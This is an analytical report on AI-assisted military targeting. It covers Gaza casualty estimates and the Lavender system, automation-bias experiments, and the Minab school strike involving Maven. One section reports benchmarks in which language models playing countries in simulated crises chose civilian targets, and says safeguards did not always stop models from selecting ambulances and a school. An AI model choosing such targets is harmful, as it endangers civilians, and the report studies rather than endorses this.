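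The interviewers could not enter northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, so they questioned people displaced from those areas. They also missed any family with no survivors. Both problems probably lowered the estimate. However, one pair of interviewers recorded 100 of the 393 deaths, which may have raised it. Without their interviews, the estimate falls to 64,100, still well above the ministry's figure.

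*Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip* (Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues, 2025) uses capture-recapture, which estimates missing deaths from the overlap between lists of the dead. Suppose one list has 600 names, another has 500, and 300 names appear on both. The first list includes 60% of the people on the second. If it also includes 60% of all deaths, 1,000 people died.

The team compared hospital lists, a ministry online survey and obituaries on social media. They estimated 64,260 deaths from injury by 30 June 2024, with an interval of 55,298 to 78,525. This estimate is 70% higher than the 37,877 deaths that the ministry reported. The Lancet's press release, in Scimex's *Deaths from traumatic injury in Gaza ‘exceptionally high’ and under-reported*, incorrectly gives the increase as 41%, which is how far the ministry's number is below the estimate.

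A third estimate, by Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation*, puts the toll at 78,318 by the end of 2024, with an interval of 70,614 to 87,504. They corrected the reported totals for under-reporting using rates from Jamaluddine's team, so their estimate is not independent of that team's work. The survey, however, did not use the ministry's lists and found a similar undercount. The ministry's own total had passed 72,200 by 16 March 2026, according to *Fragmented geographies and trauma pathways in the Middle East*.

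In the survey, women, children and people over 64 made up 56.2% of violent deaths, with an interval of 50.4% to 61.9%. The figure from the ministry's lists is 54%. Many of the men who died were also civilians, so neither figure is the civilian share.

The survey does allow a rough estimate of that share. It puts violent deaths at 32,900 for men aged 18 to 64 and 16,600 for women of the same age. If civilian men were at least as likely to die as women, then at least 16,600 of the men were civilians and at most 16,300 were fighters. On that assumption, at least 78% of all the people killed were civilians. The survey also found 8,470 men of that age missing. If every missing person is dead and all of those men were fighters, the civilian share falls to about 72%.

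The estimate's weak point is its assumption about risk. Among children aged 12 to 17, the interviewers recorded the violent deaths of 31 boys and 11 girls. The civilian share is lower than the estimate if some of those boys were fighters, and higher if boys and men spent more time in dangerous places.

### Where the 83% figure comes from

The best-known estimate of the civilian share is based on a classified Israeli military intelligence database. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reports that in May 2025 the database listed 47,653 people as active in the two armed wings. The army considered 7,330 of them certainly dead and 1,570 probably dead, or 8,900 in all. Subtracting these from the Health Ministry's total at the time, 53,000 deaths, leaves about 44,100 people, or 83%.

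The calculation counts everyone killed as a civilian unless the database lists them as dead. But the database omits fighters whom the army killed and could not identify, as well as gunmen who never formally joined either group. The intelligence sources thought the true number of dead militants was probably higher than 8,900. The database also omits Hamas politicians, whom Israel treats as legitimate targets, although +972 considers targeting them a violation of international law.

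Israeli officials have given much higher numbers of dead fighters. The table shows the civilian share each number would imply, first with the ministry's total and then with a total of about 81,000. The second total assumes that the ministry was still missing 35% of deaths in May 2025.

| Fighters killed | Origin of the number | Civilian share of 53,000 | Civilian share of 81,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
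| 7,330 | Database, certain deaths | 86% | 91% |
| 8,900 | Database, certain and probable | 83% | 89% |
| 17,000 | Army's Southern Command, late 2024 | 68% | 79% |
| 20,000 | Israel's chief of staff, January 2025 | 62% | 75% |
| 23,000 | Military sources, June 2025 | 57% | 72% |

The right-hand column could be too high, because some of the uncounted dead may be fighters who are also missing from the Israeli numbers.

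There are also reasons to doubt the higher estimates of fighters killed. Intelligence sources told +972 that the Southern Command's figure of 17,000 was not backed by a list of names and came largely from field commanders' reports. In one case, a battalion in Rafah killed about 100 people and recorded them all as terrorists, though an officer from the battalion said only two had been armed.

The ages and sexes of the dead provide another check on the figure of 20,000 fighters killed. By the ministry's count, about 22,600 of those killed up to January 2025 were men aged 18 to 64. If 20,000 fighters had died by then, nearly nine in ten of these men would have been fighters. With the survey's larger estimate of male deaths, the proportion falls to about six in ten, which is easier to believe. But about 73% of all the dead would then have been civilians.

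The military did not at first dispute the figures in the database story, but three weeks later it called them incorrect without explaining why. The exact civilian share of the deaths remains uncertain, but the evidence for a civilian majority does not depend on the database, because women, children and older people alone account for more than half of the deaths.

### Gaza in 2014, 2021 and 2023

None of these figures separates the victims of AI-assisted strikes from other victims. Earlier wars in Gaza give a rough idea of what else might explain the toll, since Israel fought the same main enemy in the same territory.

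The 2014 war lasted from 8 July to 26 August, according to *The burden of war-injury in the Palestinian health care sector* (Mosleh, Dalal and colleagues, 2018). The paper's published correction gives about 2,200 deaths, most of them civilian. The 2021 war lasted eleven days, and an Israeli official called it the first "AI war", according to The Conversation. In the 2023 lecture, the officer said that the system for rating people was first used in the 2021 war, to find commanders of Hamas missile squads. The 2021 death toll and the civilian shares for both wars below are approximate United Nations figures.

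| | 2014 | 2021 | 2023, to the November truce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 50 | 11 | 48 |
| Targets per day | 100 to 200 | 100 to 200 | 423 in the first 26 days |
| Palestinian deaths | about 2,200 | about 260 | about 15,000 |
| Deaths per day | 44 | 24 | about 310 |
| Civilian share | about 65% | about half | 67%, by an Israeli claim |

The range of 100 to 200 targets a day is +972's figure for earlier fighting in general, not a count for either war. The 67% figure comes from an army spokesman who told CNN in December 2023 that Israel had killed two civilians for every militant. The civilian share barely changed from 2014 if he was right, but rose a great deal if the database is closer to the truth.

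The sex of the dead is less disputed. Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues found that 92% of those killed in the conflict between 2000 and 2022 were male, compared with about 60% of those on the ministry's list for the first three weeks of the 2023 war. The female share was higher on that list than on the one covering the whole first year. This fits the officers' account of early strikes on family homes, though any heavy bombing of residential areas would have a similar effect.

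The 2021 war is evidence that the software alone did not cause the later death toll. Israel already had the software, and fewer people died per day than in the 2014 war. But the 2021 war was short, Israel did not invade on the ground, and the army used the software to find commanders rather than tens of thousands of ordinary fighters.

Deaths per day were about seven times higher in the 2023 war than in the 2014 war, while targets per day were only two to four times higher. Deaths per target must have roughly doubled or tripled, so even if AI had supplied every extra target, the extra targets alone would not explain the rise in deaths. Lavender could still be partly responsible for the rise in deaths per target if the air force was hitting more family homes and fewer empty buildings. Deaths per target is only an approximate measure because ground fighting also killed people in both wars.

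### Looser rules, larger bombs, fuller houses

At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, while Hamas gunmen were still inside Israel, Israel's military leadership changed its rules of engagement. According to Kingsley, the order let mid-ranking officers attack even the lowest-ranking fighters and risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers could often strike only if they expected no civilian deaths. They were sometimes allowed to risk five, and rarely ten or more. Under an order on 8 October, strikes could endanger no more than 500 civilians a day in total, but the leadership removed that limit two days later.

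The order came about two weeks before the reported decision to rely on Lavender, and the death toll also rose before that decision. *Mortality risk for healthcare workers and journalists in the Gaza Strip* (Incardona, Bellerba and colleagues, 2026) cites 1,946 deaths from 7 to 14 October, about 243 a day. That is more than five times the daily average for 2014. During that period the air force was striking targets from its prewar target bank, though the Gospel may have helped to fill it.

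The rate then rose to at least 400 a day between 15 and 26 October, judging by the ministry's first list of names, before falling to just under 300 a day until the truce. The reported approval of Lavender came in the middle of the deadliest period, but the totals are too coarse to show whether deaths rose before or after it.

The attacks on Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Islamic Jihad, show how looser rules could raise the death toll from striking the same target. When Israel bombed his house in 2014, officers first telephoned neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof. Everyone escaped, including him. The order of 7 October made roof warnings optional, and officers told Kingsley's team that they rarely used them afterwards. On 10 October a one-ton guided bomb hit his siblings' home without warning, killing him and 20 relatives. Israel had known who he was for at least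 nine years, so it didn't need Lavender to identify him as a militant.

Bombs of 1,000 or 2,000 pounds made up 90% of the munitions that Israel dropped in the first two weeks. By November the air force was running low on the kits that turn unguided bombs into guided ones. The military says that most of its munitions were precision-guided, which is consistent with a US intelligence estimate, reported by CNN, that about 45% were unguided.

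Gaza was also crowded in 2014 and 2021, so its overall density can't explain the difference between the wars. But in 2023, people fleeing their homes filled the houses still standing. The Malaka family's house in Gaza City had 16 residents before the war and 52 people inside when Israel bombed it on 16 November, killing at least 42 of them.

Officers often estimated how many people were in a building by assuming that its residents had left at the same rate as others in the neighbourhood, a rate the army judged from phone use. The area around the Malakas' house was largely empty, so this method would have suggested that only a few people were inside. Better software could have reduced that kind of error, but a longer list of suspects only gave officers more houses to assess.

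The limit on civilian deaths per strike probably mattered more than Lavender's error rate. Suppose the air force bombs 100 homes from a list on which 10% of the names are wrong, and ten bystanders die in each. The strikes kill 1,000 bystanders and ten wrongly listed men, a total of 1,010 civilians. A perfect list would prevent the ten mistaken strikes and save 110 civilians, about 11% of the total. A limit of five bystander deaths per strike would save at least 500.

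B. described a similar case to +972. He said the army cut the limit from 15 civilians to five after a week, then later raised it again. The lower limit made it very hard to attack, he said, because officers could no longer bomb a house when the whole family was home. Kingsley gives a different chronology, in which the limit for most strikes on low-ranking fighters fell from 20 to ten on 5 November. In B.'s account, which is one officer's memory, the number of possible strikes changed with the limit while the software stayed the same.

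### Could the army have done it without AI?

The order of 7 October made tens of thousands of junior fighters eligible for attack, but Israel had not routinely tracked them and didn't know who many of them were. In earlier wars, intelligence staff built a case against each person before the air force could bomb his home, which was feasible for a few dozen senior commanders. Kingsley's sources said that in 2023 the air force used up much of the existing target bank within days. On this view, without the software, the new rules would soon have left officers with permission to bomb people they couldn't find.

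How much difference AI made depends partly on how long a manual check would have taken, which +972's sources describe only as lengthy. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If each check took an hour, 200 officers working ten hours a day would need less than three weeks. If each took a full working day, they would need six months, by which time much of the population had fled and the home addresses were of little use.

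The opposing argument is that commanders wanted a very heavy bombardment and would have found another way to carry it out. Officers recalled being told to bomb whatever they could. The air force destroyed some high-rise buildings mainly for deterrence, according to one of +972's sources, and those strikes required no list of suspects. If analysts had run out of named fighters, commanders could have lowered the standard of evidence or attacked more buildings. B. thought the software was more dependable than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, so having people select the targets instead might not have spared civilians.

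Israel also had other ways to get names. Sources told +972 that the intelligence database of 47,653 people drew on the armed groups' own documents, which the army had acquired. That list is longer than Lavender's, and compiling it didn't require predicting who was a militant. But if the army acquired the documents only after its troops entered Gaza, the list could not have replaced Lavender in October.

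Some of the effect that people attribute to AI may come from simpler automation. Kingsley describes one method that compared a phone's location with its owner's home address and flagged a match, which requires only a fixed rule and no machine learning. If "Where's Daddy?" worked the same way, the home strikes depended as much on Israel's control of Gaza's phone networks as on AI.

Timing also limits how much of the toll Lavender can explain. One officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, and that the army stopped it mainly to save bombs. That is hard to reconcile with an approval two weeks into the war, or with another officer's statement that the full list went into the tracking programs only after ground troops had entered Gaza. But if the mass strikes on junior fighters' homes had ended by the November truce, they did not contribute to the deaths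 that came later, which were more than two thirds of the total. The ministry counted 49,090 deaths by January 2025, and about 15,000 of them had occurred by the truce. Other AI tools may have contributed to the later deaths.

The civilian share of deaths was also very high later in the war. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) reports data from ACLED, an organisation that tracks political violence, that imply a share of about 94% in the six months after Israel broke a ceasefire in March 2025. According to +972's sources, the army had stopped generating junior targets in bulk for strikes on homes by spring 2024, and most of the homes were damaged or destroyed. The civilian share could therefore be this high without the practice that made Lavender notorious.

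ACLED's figure has the same weakness as the 83%. It compares all deaths with only the fighters' deaths that ACLED could find in sources including Israeli and Hamas statements (The New Arab, *15 out of every 16 people killed by Israel in Gaza*, 2025). If twice as many fighters died as ACLED found, the civilian share would be about 88%. The figure also doesn't rule out a role for AI in that phase, because it is unclear what software Israel used in 2025.

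The evidence suggests that the change in rules raised the death toll more than Lavender did. The rules changed first, they applied to every strike, and deaths rose sharply before the reported approval of mass lists. Lavender probably added strikes on family homes during some weeks of autumn 2023, since several officers independently describe using it for that purpose. Without records of which strikes began with its list, nobody can say how many people those extra strikes killed. Lavender's effect also depended on the new rules, because officers could not have bombed most of the homes on its list under the old ones. Officers in turn needed some list to make full use of the new rules.

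### When every target is lawful

Most criticism of Lavender concerns mistakes and poor checking. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, are concerned that even if every name is correct, software that finds targets in bulk removes a practical limit on lawful attacks. Armies also hold back for moral and pragmatic reasons, so losing that limit matters most where hatred between the two sides has already weakened those reasons.

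Gaza fits much of this description. Low-ranking Hamas fighters were lawful targets in 2014, but Israel generally didn't bomb them at home. In October 2023 its leaders chose to drop that restraint, and Lavender made the men easier to find. Each strike still had to meet the legal test of proportionality, which forbids civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military gain. But that test applies to each attack separately, so an army could pass it thousands of times and still destroy most of a city. The short-lived cap of 500 endangered civilians a day covered all strikes together, but the military leadership was free to drop it.

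A long list of targets made continued bombing possible, but supplies and politics still limited how much took place. Israel's use of munitions in Gaza fell from nearly 15,000 a month in October and November 2023 to fewer than 2,500 a month between February and May 2024, although the army still had far more people on its target list than it had attacked. Officers attributed the end of the mass home strikes to American pressure and to the need to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon.

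Shereshevsky and Shany suggest tightening the proportionality rule for AI-assisted strikes. Lawyers could presume a strike illegal if the expected civilian deaths exceed a fixed number, or the law could allow such strikes only against high-value targets. The second rule would have barred most of the home strikes that +972's sources described, since the targets were junior. But governments would have to agree on what counts as high-value, and Shereshevsky warns that a stricter rule could reward an armed group for placing more of its fighters among civilians.

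## Do people approve strikes more readily when a machine recommends them?

Some of the officers who used Lavender approved a name after about 20 seconds. They may have trusted the software too much, or they may have been doing what their commanders asked. Better training might correct misplaced trust, but it would do little if the officers were following orders. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether soldiers trust such software too much. In experiments so far, soldiers have trusted software about as much as they trusted human analysts, or less.

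### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. A person may follow its wrong advice, or fail to act because it gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative.

Both automation bias (trusting a machine too much) and aversion (trusting it too little) have contributed to deaths. During the 2003 Iraq war, crews of American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, the operators followed the system's threat classification although they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn,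 Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats this as a case of aversion, because the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

How trust in the software affects civilians depends on what it recommends. Suppose it proposes 100 houses as targets, and ten of them are mistakes. Staff who approve everything bomb all ten. Staff who check carefully and find half the mistakes bomb five. Staff who distrust the software and reject 30 proposals at random bomb seven of the ten on average, and they also spare any bystanders in the other houses they rejected. Distrust saves lives in this case, even if the army regards it as a failure. But if the software warns that a family is living next to a target, staff who distrust it are more likely to go ahead with the strike.

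### A replica of a real targeting system

The study closest to the situation in Gaza is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a replica of a military's decision-support system for targeting and tested strike decisions in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Some participants received intelligence from the software and others from human intelligence officers.

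Participants in Shereshevsky's study approved strikes more readily when the information came from humans, especially when expected civilian harm was high. He reports no evidence of automation bias, but stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The researchers also tested whether explaining the software's recommendation would change the result. According to Shereshevsky, more detailed information eliminated the gap between the groups. The paper's abstract, which the security expert Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports only that it narrowed the gap. Neither source gives the size of the gap.

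Designers often propose such explanations as a safeguard, and according to the abstract, they lead to more thoughtful evaluation. But if the gap closed because participants approved more of the software's targets, an army that added explanations would carry out more strikes. Civilians would be safer only if the explanations also helped officers find mistakes, and approval rates alone cannot show whether they did.

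According to a reader's summary of the paper's tables in the comments under Schneier's post, approval was also higher among men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the enemy. Vengefulness may have a stronger effect on officers who have just lost friends than on survey respondents.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

An earlier experiment, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), measured what people do when a machine's advice is wrong. It gave 9,000 adults in nine countries either seven or ten seconds to identify aircraft as their own side's or an adversary's from the shape of the wings and tail. An adviser, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively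 tested or still in testing.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which then levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own understanding.

In May 2025, Kahn and Horowitz, working with Samotin, repeated the test on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, cadets switched to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Among only the trials with wrong advice, and after adjustment for age, sex, knowledge of AI and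 skill at the task, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

The cadets' greater ability could explain part of the difference. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. But the gap remained after adjusting for practice scores. The two surveys also took place three years apart, and AI became much more familiar in that time.

Kahn and colleagues also found that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and they conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. That comparison looks unsound because they counted everyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice, and they seem to have included people whose first answer was already right. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials with AI advice, and the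 analysis contains 516. If it had included only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, as the paper describes, the number should have been much smaller.

The same experiment tested more directly whether people favor advice from a machine. Cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time after advice from an AI and 6.1% after advice from a human, a difference that is not statistically significant. The adviser's described level of testing had a larger effect, with cadets switching 8.5% of the time when the researchers called the adviser extensively tested and 4.6% when the researchers did not. The paper doesn't explain why its tables show overall switching rates about twice as high as its text does, so the exact rates are uncertain.

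### Labels on a gunner's screen

An Australian experiment tested a decision closer to the moment of firing. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers to play a gunner protecting a patrol with a remote-controlled weapon. Each trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, each showing a person, and had orders to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those object-recognition software adds, and some of the labels were wrong.

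Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions, although the trainees made enough mistakes that correct labels could have helped. In the sharper version of one set of clips, the published estimates imply that trainees decided correctly more than nine times in ten when the person carried a rifle, but when the person carried a camera and posed no threat, they still shot about seven times in ten.

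The researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be inaccurate, which may have led them to ignore the labels. The experiment had only 81 participants, so it could also have missed a modest effect. The trainees could see the person for themselves, whereas an officer who receives a name from Lavender sees no comparable evidence unless he opens the intelligence file.

### When a language model chooses the target

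In the aircraft and video experiments, the researchers set how often the advice was wrong. In practice, how much a careless review matters depends on how many bad recommendations reach the reviewer. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested this for large language models by having GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 act as countries in 90 simulated crises. Newer models have since replaced all three.

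Every model chose some civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also chose more harmful strikes as a crisis went on. Drinkall scored each possible strike for simulated civilian casualties, and the average score of the chosen strikes rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

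A newer test had similar results. In November 2026 the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il reported that models tested by the company Vals AI had selected civilians, ambulances and a school in Iran as military targets, and that existing safeguards did not always prevent this.

Neither result gives an error rate for a system in use. Drinkall tested general-purpose models, not including Claude, the model that Palantir added to Maven, and warns that the benchmark does not predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. The models chose actions in an invented crisis, and no officer reviewed their choices. Staff who use Maven mostly ask a model to summarise reports or draft options based on real intelligence. The benchmark is a reason to test a military model before using it, but it cannot show how many civilians any army has killed by following a model's recommendation.

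### Why war may differ from a survey

The experiments seem to conflict with the testimony from Gaza. One officer, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas*, described his role as no more than "a stamp of approval". Military leaders describe the human role differently. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Iran war, wrote in a March 2026 post that humans would always make the final decision (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). The Israeli military takes the same position, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*. But a person can make the final decision and still have too little time or information to find a mistake, a concern critics raised at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster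 than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

A survey cannot reproduce some of the conditions in which officers work. The West Point test had a time limit, but the cadets had no quota to meet and no commander waiting for the answer. The Conversation quotes an Israeli source from +972's investigation who recalled, "We were constantly being pressured: bring us more targets." The median participant in the West Point test also finished in 12 minutes, while an officer on a long shift during a war may stop checking because he is tired, even if he would be sceptical of the same software in a survey.

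Using a reliable system for a long time could also produce a bias that a short experiment misses. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors with software that is constantly accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. About half the advice in the aircraft test was wrong, whereas officers using Lavender had heard that it was right 90% of the time. If they saw few mistakes, or never learned of them, they had little reason to become more careful.

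A colleague of the officer who called himself a stamp of approval said that the machine "did it coldly" and that this "made it easier". Dobos and colleagues call a similar idea moral buffering. People may hand a painful decision to a machine because doing so spares them some of the guilt, whether or not they think the machine is more accurate. An experiment in which nobody dies is unlikely to measure this well.

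People may also accept a machine's advice only when it agrees with their prejudices. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, reports three experiments on public-sector decisions. Participants overrode an algorithm when other evidence contradicted it, but selectively followed advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. An officer who already suspects most young men in a district might likewise be quicker to accept a machine's recommendation to strike one of them. Average approval rates could then show no general bias towards machines, even though the software made it easier to approve strikes on one group.

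### Trust or orders?

The testimony about Lavender suggests that officers approved strikes quickly because of their orders more than because they trusted the software. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each name said he handled dozens a day. Even 60 names would have taken only 20 minutes, so the reviews alone did not fill his day. He was brief because the procedure required little more. Officers had checked more thoroughly until the army changed its instructions, and there is no sign that their opinion of the software changed at the same time.

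The higher limits on civilian deaths were also orders. An officer who approved a strike in 2023 that was expected to kill 15 civilians was applying the new limit, and could have approved the same strike if a human analyst had found the target.

Kahn and colleagues think the first reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. The New York Times's interviews support the weaker claim that only some units required further evidence. A general human tendency to trust machines does not easily explain such differences between units with the same software.

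Settling the question would require comparing how often the same officers, under the same orders, approve wrong targets from software and equally wrong targets from human analysts. An army could measure this in an exercise by planting false files among real ones, labelling half as the software's work and half as an analyst's, and then repeating the test with a quota and a time limit. If officers approved 10% of the false files without a quota and 40% with one, whichever label the files carried, the orders would be responsible for the increase. If the quota raised approval to 40% for the software's files but only to 15% for the analyst's, most of the increase for the software's files would come from deference to the machine, brought out by the pressure. Wartime records of review times, approvals and later corrections could provide the same comparison, if the two kinds of target were similar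 enough.

Even clear evidence that officers approved strikes because of their orders would not rule out automation bias among the commanders who gave those orders. If the commanders relied on the 90% figure for Lavender more than the army's sample justified, every officer who followed the procedure repeated their error.

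## Has AI harmed or spared civilians in Iran and Ukraine?

On the first morning of the Iran war, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed about 157 people, most of them children. Critics cite this strike more often than any other as a failure of AI-enabled targeting. Officials have mainly blamed an out-of-date record, and nobody has shown publicly that software caused the mistake. In Ukraine, short-range drones kill hundreds of civilians a year, but people fly nearly all of them.

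### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school had two storeys, with boys on the ground floor and girls above. The building was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and was still on the same block as the base. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) uses satellite images to show how the two were separated. A wall had stood between them since 2015, new entrances were added later, and a play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

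When teachers learned on 28 February that war had begun, they started phoning parents to come and collect their children. Many parents had half an hour's notice or less. Witnesses quoted by Airwars (2026) said the first missile came between 11:16 and 11:20 a.m., although the provincial governor said it was about 10:45. Staff had sent some of the waiting children to the prayer room, which one of the missiles hit.

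Iranian officials reported 40 dead within hours, then 168, then at least 175. In April, Minab's prosecutor lowered the official toll from 168 to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Rescuers could not at first identify about 40% of the bodies, many of which were in pieces, so the early lists could easily have counted some people twice. Airwars, which looks for independent sources for each name, records at least 157 deaths, including 123 children. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cites Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 adults, but the 168 may be the old total for all deaths, misreported as the number of children.

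The weapon that hit the school was almost certainly an American Tomahawk cruise missile. A verified video shows one hitting the naval base beside the school, and no other country in the war is known to have them. The video doesn't show the strike on the school, but a preliminary US military inquiry attributed that strike to a Tomahawk too, according to *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues, New York Times, March). President Trump had suggested, without evidence, that Iran was responsible.

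The Pentagon has still not published its findings, which CNN reports reached US Central Command in April. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. More than 120 days after the strike, the government had not directly accepted blame, the Associated Press (2026) reported. In September a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes, according to *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (Global Issues, 2026). Shalev writes that the charge over Minab was "launching an indiscriminate attack" and that the investigators contacted Washington three times without a reply.

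The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, according to O'Connor's Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The article summarises press reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Most of those reports depend on anonymous officials. They also treat three different faults as one: an outdated record, a software error, and a review that staff cut short.

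### A stale record

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of potential targets, and each entry has an agency responsible for updating it. According to Barnes and colleagues, Central Command received DIA data that still labelled the school as a military target, and its officers used that data to set the coordinates for the strike.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises Los Angeles Times reporting, says that an analyst had flagged the change in 2019 in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the target database. Commanders never saw the note. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

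The age of the imagery explains only part of this. The Decoder cites a report that it was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the play area had been visible for two years, and Reuters found coloured walls in satellite images from 2018. An analyst who looked carefully at the old imagery should therefore have seen signs of a school. The bigger failure was that nobody transferred this information to the record officers used.

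Such a failure can happen without AI. In 1999 the CIA relied on old maps and wrongly identified a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The building was the Chinese embassy, and the American air strike killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had checked the site.

### A machine's error

Software could have caused the strike if, for example, an image-recognition model mistook the school for a military building or a program produced the wrong coordinates. No public evidence shows that either happened. The investigators considered whether AI models or other data-processing programs were responsible, and officials told Barnes and colleagues that new technology was an unlikely cause and human error was more likely. But an army that relies on Maven has reasons to blame an old database instead, so their account is weaker evidence than a published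 log of how the school became a target would be.

Maven was involved in planning the campaign. The Washington Post's sources said that it suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, but they were describing the whole campaign and did not say that Maven had suggested the school. A former senior defence official warned the newspaper against assuming that it had, because the United States had been compiling targets in Iran for decades and the site was probably already on a list. Klare writes that the school was on an AI-generated list, but calls AI's role in the strike unclear.

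Accounts of Claude's role in Maven also differ. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to Barnes and colleagues, Claude helps officers identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

Palantir and Anthropic declined to comment to The Washington Post in March. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. In September, Outlook India reported Palantir's position that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Neither statement settles whether the companies' software contributed to the strike, and Palantir has a commercial interest in the answer.

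If Maven took the school from the DIA's records, people had made the original mistake years before, but Maven's design could still be partly to blame. A list that ranks targets by importance can make a record from 2013 look as reliable as one from last week unless it clearly shows each record's age. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that software now does so much of the work of combining intelligence that design flaws can easily have outsized effects.

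### A review cut short

Three sources told CNN that the platform staff use to develop targets contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officers repeatedly ignored these for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Common Dreams reports that the warnings went to senior military officials. They are separate from the analyst's 2019 note, which commanders never received. If the account is right, commanders were warned that the data was old and could have caught the mistake before the missiles were launched.

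Other reports also suggest that staff skipped checks. Three people familiar with US procedures told The Washington Post that staff may not have vetted older targets again because the operation was so fast and so large. US doctrine includes an optional step for checking the intelligence behind a target, and The Decoder says it is unclear whether anyone took it. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that US forces had improved their safeguards in recent years, such as by using several intelligence sources and teams that advised on civilians near a target.

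AI could plausibly have contributed here. If Maven helped planners assemble more targets than analysts could check, some old records would have gone through unexamined. One person told The Washington Post that the number of targets moving through the database could have overwhelmed the staff, and another said planners had added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war.

But the missiles hit the school within the first few hours, and planners had probably chosen the target before the war began. The pace of fighting therefore can't explain why nobody had rechecked it. If rechecking a file took an hour, fifty analysts working eight hours a day could have gone through the United States' 1,000 first-day targets in two and a half days. The check may take much longer in practice, but staff could have started with the oldest files. The shortage of specialists also predates most of the software.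 Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that in 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs.

The best-supported explanation is that the error began in the database and went uncorrected because nobody checked the record. The record would have been just as wrong without Maven, though staff might have had fewer targets to review and caught the error. Nobody has published how many files they had to check or how long they had.

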